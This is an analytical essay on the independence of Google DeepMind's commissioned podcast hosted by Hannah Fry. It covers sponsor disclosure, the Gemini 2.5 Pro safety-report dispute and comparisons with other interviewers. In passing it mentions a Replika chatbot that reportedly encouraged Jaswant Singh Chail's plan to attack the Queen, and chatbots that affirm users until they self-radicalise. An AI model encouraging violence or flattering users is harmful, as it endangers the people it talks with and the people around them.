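Almost any listener can tell from the title that the podcast comes from Google DeepMind. Fry names the company at the start of the Legg episode and introduces Legg by his job there. She does not say in her introduction or closing remarks that the company pays for the programme.

The written disclosure depends on where people listen. The line "Commissioned by Google DeepMind" disappeared from the audio notes in December 2025, but it was still in the video description of the Legg episode, Google DeepMind's *The arrival of AGI*, at the end of a long list of credits. The company had therefore not abandoned the disclosure, though someone using a podcast app could easily miss it. The radio service Global Player has the line at the bottom of its page for the 2024 episode *The Ethics of AI Assistants with Iason Gabriel*, but "By Hannah Fry" appears at the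 top, as if the programme were her own.

News reports don't always mention the podcast's connection to Google DeepMind. The Decoder left it out of its article on the August 2024 interview with Hassabis, but in *DeepMind Vice President sees AI on the brink of a fundamental shift* it said that Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, had spoken on "a company podcast".

Researchers have studied disclosure mainly through native advertising, paid material that looks like a publication's ordinary articles. They typically show people such an article, vary the wording or position of the label, and ask them what they think they have read. Many participants don't recognise the advertising, and those who do often trust it less. These findings apply only partly to this podcast, because it is named after its sponsor.

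Listeners may also know that Google DeepMind makes the podcast but still assume that Fry, a familiar BBC presenter, chooses the guests and has the final say over the edit. An experiment could test this by playing the same ten minutes to two groups, telling only one of them who commissioned the podcast, and asking both who they thought controlled it and how far they trusted it. No such experiment is known. Even perfect disclosure of who paid wouldn't tell listeners which objections are missing.

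### Accurate explanations and balanced subjects

The Legg interview supports the claim that the podcast's explanations are accurate fairly well. Legg defines his terms clearly, gets his arithmetic right and volunteers several weaknesses. But accurate explanations don't show that the podcast gives a fair picture of AI, because the series could still leave out subjects that its sponsor would rather avoid.

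The podcast covers some of the harm that AI might do. The Gabriel episode has short sections on deception, inequality between people with different access to AI agents, and unfair outcomes. Gabriel, a Google DeepMind researcher, was discussing his own paper, and these were unflattering subjects for a company developing AI assistants. A defender can fairly cite this episode against the claim that the podcast only celebrates the technology.

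The August 2024 episode with Anca Dragan, who led the company's work on AI safety and alignment, is less helpful to the defence. Alignment means getting an AI to do what people actually want. According to the description of Google DeepMind's *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024), the episode would cover the serious questions of why alignment matters and how to prevent "existential threats". The title puns on "OK boomer", a phrase people use to dismiss their elders, and "doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. The joke was an odd choice for an episode in which the company's own head of safety discussed that danger.

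The notes recommended two Google DeepMind documents as further reading, "Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework" and "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities". Both are relevant and explain how the company planned to detect dangerous abilities in its models, but a listener who read them would not come across anyone who thought the plan was too weak. The company could have added a critic's paper to the reading list even if it wanted only its own staff as guests.

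## How Fry's role differs from that of independent journalists

Here, an independent journalist is a reporter or interviewer who is not paid or commissioned by the company they cover. The table compares such a reporter at a news organisation with Fry on the podcast.

| | Fry on the podcast | Reporter at a news organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Google DeepMind | The news organisation |
| Who can stop publication | Google DeepMind, as the publisher | The reporter's own editor or publisher |
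| Usual sources | The company's staff | Staff, documents, former staff, rivals and critics |
| After a guest makes a safety claim | Fry can ask a follow-up question during the recording | The reporter can look for evidence before publishing, and return to the claim later |

Google DeepMind is not known to have stopped an episode. Companies also have some influence over reporters they don't pay, because they decide who gets to interview the chief executive.

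The last row probably matters most to the public. An interviewer can use only what she knows on the day of the recording, while a reporter can check the answer against a document, call someone who disagrees, and go back to the company with a better question.

### The safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A dispute in 2025 is an example of that kind of checking. In May 2024, Google and 15 other organisations made voluntary promises at an AI summit in Seoul. AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has the full text. The companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them and to be publicly transparent about how they did so. They also promised to "explain how, if at all, external actors", such as governments, took part. They could hold back details that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets, and the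 text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following March without a model card, the document in which it usually describes its safety tests. The dates below come mainly from TIME, which reported on the dispute that August, and from Fortune (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model, saying that it beats its rivals by "meaningful margins" |
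| 2 April | A spokesperson tells Fortune that Google tested the model before release and that a safety report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, tells the news site TechCrunch that there is no report because the release is "experimental" |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card with a brief section on safety |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document with test results, which mentions outside testers but doesn't name them |
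| 29 August | Sixty British parliamentarians accuse Google DeepMind of breaking its promises |

Doshi said that Google limits the release of experimental models so it can collect feedback before the full launch. But TIME pointed out that a few days earlier, Google had given this model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, released the parliamentarians' open letter. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to disclose who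 the outside testers were and when they did their work.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. A spokesperson said its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.

Most readers would take that to mean that the institute had checked Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, but TIME established that it hadn't. Google told the magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March. About five months after the release, it also named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The reporter got all of this from the company and didn't need a leak.

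The letter overstated the accusation about delay, because the promises had no deadline. The accusation about outside testers is stronger, because Google had promised to explain their part in the assessment but for months did not say who they were. PauseAI made a similar distinction in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, accusing Google of breaking only "the spirit" of the promise to assess risks but of explicitly breaking the one about outsiders.

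The coverage had flaws. The campaigners gave TIME the letter as an exclusive, so they had some influence over how the story began, although the reporter included Google's side and noted that OpenAI and xAI had also released products without prompt safety reports. Both TIME and Nolan put the Seoul summit in February 2024, three months too early, and they disagree about whether the first model card had six pages or eight. None of this affects TIME's findings on the timing of the institute's tests.

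The dispute was not the main subject of any of the podcast's eleven episodes from December 2025 to November 2026, though a guest may have mentioned it in passing. Shane Legg told Fry in December 2025 that the company tests its models before release, giving her an opening to ask which outsiders take part, and when.

### Two cases from 2026

In August 2026 reporters learned that Google was moving its responsible AI team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, closer to the staff who handle lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that some people inside the company feared the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reported a fear about the team's access. These were predictions,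 and nobody is known to have shown that the move has weakened a safety test. But an employee with these fears is much more likely to tell a reporter in confidence than to tell Fry on a programme that the employer publishes.

The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to a strategic role as chairman that same month, and that Google concentrated its AI leadership in California under Koray Kavukcuoglu, after delays and the loss of some senior people. That made Kavukcuoglu the obvious person to ask about the responsibility team when he came on the podcast in November, but it is unclear whether Fry did.

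Google handled its next major model more cautiously than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 30 September it said it would keep Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the general public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has a section on independent external testing and another on outside tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. According to PauseAI, the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't mention external testing at all. Outside pressure, the model's greater abilities and new laws may each have contributed to the change.

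One such law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. The Seoul promises left Google room to argue on both points. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state. Journalists will still have work to do, because a company can publish on time and still choose flattering tests.

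### Lex Fridman's questions to Hassabis

The American podcaster Lex Fridman records long, sponsor-supported interviews with scientists and technology executives. Google DeepMind doesn't commission him, so he was freer than Fry to challenge Hassabis when he interviewed him in July 2025.

Lex Fridman began his interview with more praise than Fry usually gives. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he introduced Hassabis as "one of the most brilliant and fascinating minds in the world today" and called the conversation an honour. His first question was about an idea in Hassabis's Nobel lecture, that ordinary computers can learn to model any pattern found in nature. The question was well prepared and led to a long discussion of which problems computers can solve efficiently, but it also let Hassabis explain a favourite theory with little resistance.

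The two interviewers covered one subject closely enough to compare. Fridman was impressed by Veo 3, Google's video generator, especially by how well it imitates liquids, light and solid materials. Before asking how far the model understood the world, he gave his own view that nobody could generate such videos without understanding. He mentioned the rival theory that an AI needs a body to learn how physical things behave, but only to say that Veo 3 seemed to challenge it.

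Hassabis was more careful than his host, Fridman. He said the model had a form of understanding to the extent that it could predict the next frames coherently, and that its faults were hard to see "at least at a glance". That qualification needed a follow-up, because a video can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. A dropped ball falls four times as far in two seconds as in one, if air resistance is small. If it fell only three times as far in a generated video, few viewers would notice, but the video would mislead an engineer who used it to train a robot. Fridman said that the realism "blows my mind", when he could have asked what happens when somebody measures the motion.

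Five months later Fry asked Hassabis about this weakness in the company's simulated worlds, and he conceded it. Although the company commissions Fry, she asked a harder question on this subject than Fridman did, and her mathematical training probably helped. The exchange with Fridman comes from the first 20 minutes of a much longer conversation, so it isn't enough to judge which of them is the better interviewer. But it shows that an interviewer who is independent of a company can still ask easy questions.

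### Peston's adverts

Professional journalists can have commercial ties too. Robert Peston, ITV's political editor, has read adverts for Google's AI on his own podcast. In them he says, "I was struck by some analysis that Google has done", before reporting that AI can raise productivity by about 20 per cent. City AM's columnist thought an inattentive listener might not notice that this was an advert.

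The figure is a company's claim about its own market, and Peston presents it as something he found interesting. A listener would expect a political editor to ask which workers Google studied, what they were doing, and whether the time they saved led to more output, but those questions don't belong in an advert. The columnist also noted that Peston had recently discussed on the podcast whether AI companies were overvalued, a subject in which his advertiser has a large stake.

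The columnist didn't show that the money had changed anything Peston reported. Still, Peston isn't an independent journalist when he covers Google while taking its money, at least by the definition used here. His arrangement is in one way less open than Fry's, since his adverts appear inside a programme that listeners take to be his own, but he has more freedom because Google doesn't publish the rest of his podcast.

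### Fry's programmes for other commissioners

Fry's Google DeepMind podcast can be roughly compared with her television work for other commissioners. *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry*, a three-part BBC Two series, began on 23 February 2026. The first programme was about Jaswant Singh Chail, a teenager who exchanged 5,000 messages in three weeks with a chatbot called Sarai. According to TV Guide, Sarai encouraged him to break into Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, in an attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

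The second programme, "Death by Driverless Car", covered two cases, including the first death of a pedestrian, and asked who should be held responsible, according to Episode Calendar's *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry*. Fry met Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the car that killed the pedestrian. Elsewhere in the series she met Justin Harrison, who invented a system that recreates the voices of the dead, and a man with an AI girlfriend.

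These people differ from the podcast's guests. Some have been harmed by AI or have had to answer for what it did, and Harrison sells a product that Fry distrusted. Academics from The Open University, who are outside the industry, also advised on the series from early development to the finished programmes.

A 2026 Irish Times review of the first episode of *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry* called the episode "absorbing" and its message "stark". The reviewer thought Fry's main concern was AI "stealing our souls", more than lost jobs. Nobody is likely to describe an episode of the Google DeepMind podcast in those terms.

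Part of the contrast comes from the format, because a documentary team can spend months on one case while a podcast guest has less than an hour. The BBC series shows that Fry is willing to present serious harm from AI, but it is a poor test of how she would treat Google under another commissioner. Chail's chatbot ran on an app called Replika, and the car that killed the pedestrian belonged to Uber, so neither case involved the company that commissions her podcast.

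Fry made *The Future with Hannah Fry* for the financial news company Bloomberg, and the series covers more than AI. BBC Two showed six episodes, the last in June 2026, which TV Guide's *The Future with Hannah Fry* lists as a programme about rewilding. The channel broadcast an episode on AI in October. The Irish Times' reviewer joked in *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026) that Fry had been "hopeless" on the game show *Celebrity Traitors* but was on "much firmer ground" with machine learning.

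That review's headline was a question about whether AI might put people in zoos, as people have done with gorillas. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on humans' decisions because humans are more intelligent. People could end up in the same position if they build something more intelligent than themselves. This concern is close to an objection missing from Fry's interview with Legg, that companies shouldn't build superintelligence at all for now. A programme for another commissioner therefore covered that objection more fully than the Legg episode did.

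### What Fry says about AI and the companies

Fry gave an interview to BBC Science Focus magazine, *'I don’t think it’s that weird'* (2026), to publicise *AI Confidential*. She said her greatest fear was that AI would draw people away from one another. She said that someone who uses a chatbot as a therapist after an argument is likely to come away believing that "only you were right", whereas a human therapist might suggest another point of view. She thought it "incredibly easy to end up self-radicalising".

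She had used the same word with Hassabis two months earlier, and accepted his answer that Gemini 3 would push back. She told the magazine that whenever she chats to an AI, she now tells it to say when she is wrong. She didn't say which AI she uses, but she evidently doesn't rely on chatbots to push back unprompted, and she could usefully have asked Hassabis about that in a follow-up question.

Fry was more trusting about AI agents. She imagined one that "shuts down the power to Spain", then added that the companies knew about the risk and were trying "to reduce the risk as much as possible". She gave no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with the "crazy" race that Hassabis had described to her, since a company that was reducing risk as much as possible would presumably slow down.

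Fry speaks generously about AI companies even when Google DeepMind isn't publishing the interview. This is weak evidence against the idea that the podcast makes her hold back, since her friendliness on the podcast may simply be her opinion. But years of working with the company may have helped form that opinion. She also told readers that "we should be worried", because otherwise nothing would change, and said that AI curing all diseases was as much a fantasy as AI taking over. Those statements are more sceptical than her closing remarks after the Legg interview.

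The magazine doesn't mention that Fry presents a podcast for an AI company. The interview was edited for length, so she may have brought it up, but readers who saw her vouch for the companies' intentions would have wanted to know. Neither she nor the BBC is known to have said whether viewers of *AI Confidential* were told about the podcast. Google DeepMind, by contrast, introduces her on its podcast page as a regular host of BBC programmes. It also still lists her as working at UCL, her former university.

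### Terms that a company has published

Nobody has published the terms on which Fry works, but Anthropic, a Google DeepMind competitor that makes the Claude models, has published terms for outsiders who examine it. In October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

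Evaluation and broadcasting are different jobs. METR's staff need to examine systems and records that would take any presenter more than an afternoon to understand, and they write for people who will read a technical report. Fry has to keep a general audience listening for 50 minutes, and she needs guests who are willing to talk. A company also has less reason to fear a podcast that it could decline to renew.

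The division of power would still work for a podcast. Google DeepMind could keep the right to correct factual errors and remove trade secrets, and give the producers the final say over guests, questions and cuts. If it published those terms, a guest it had cut or a producer it had overruled could point to the broken promise.
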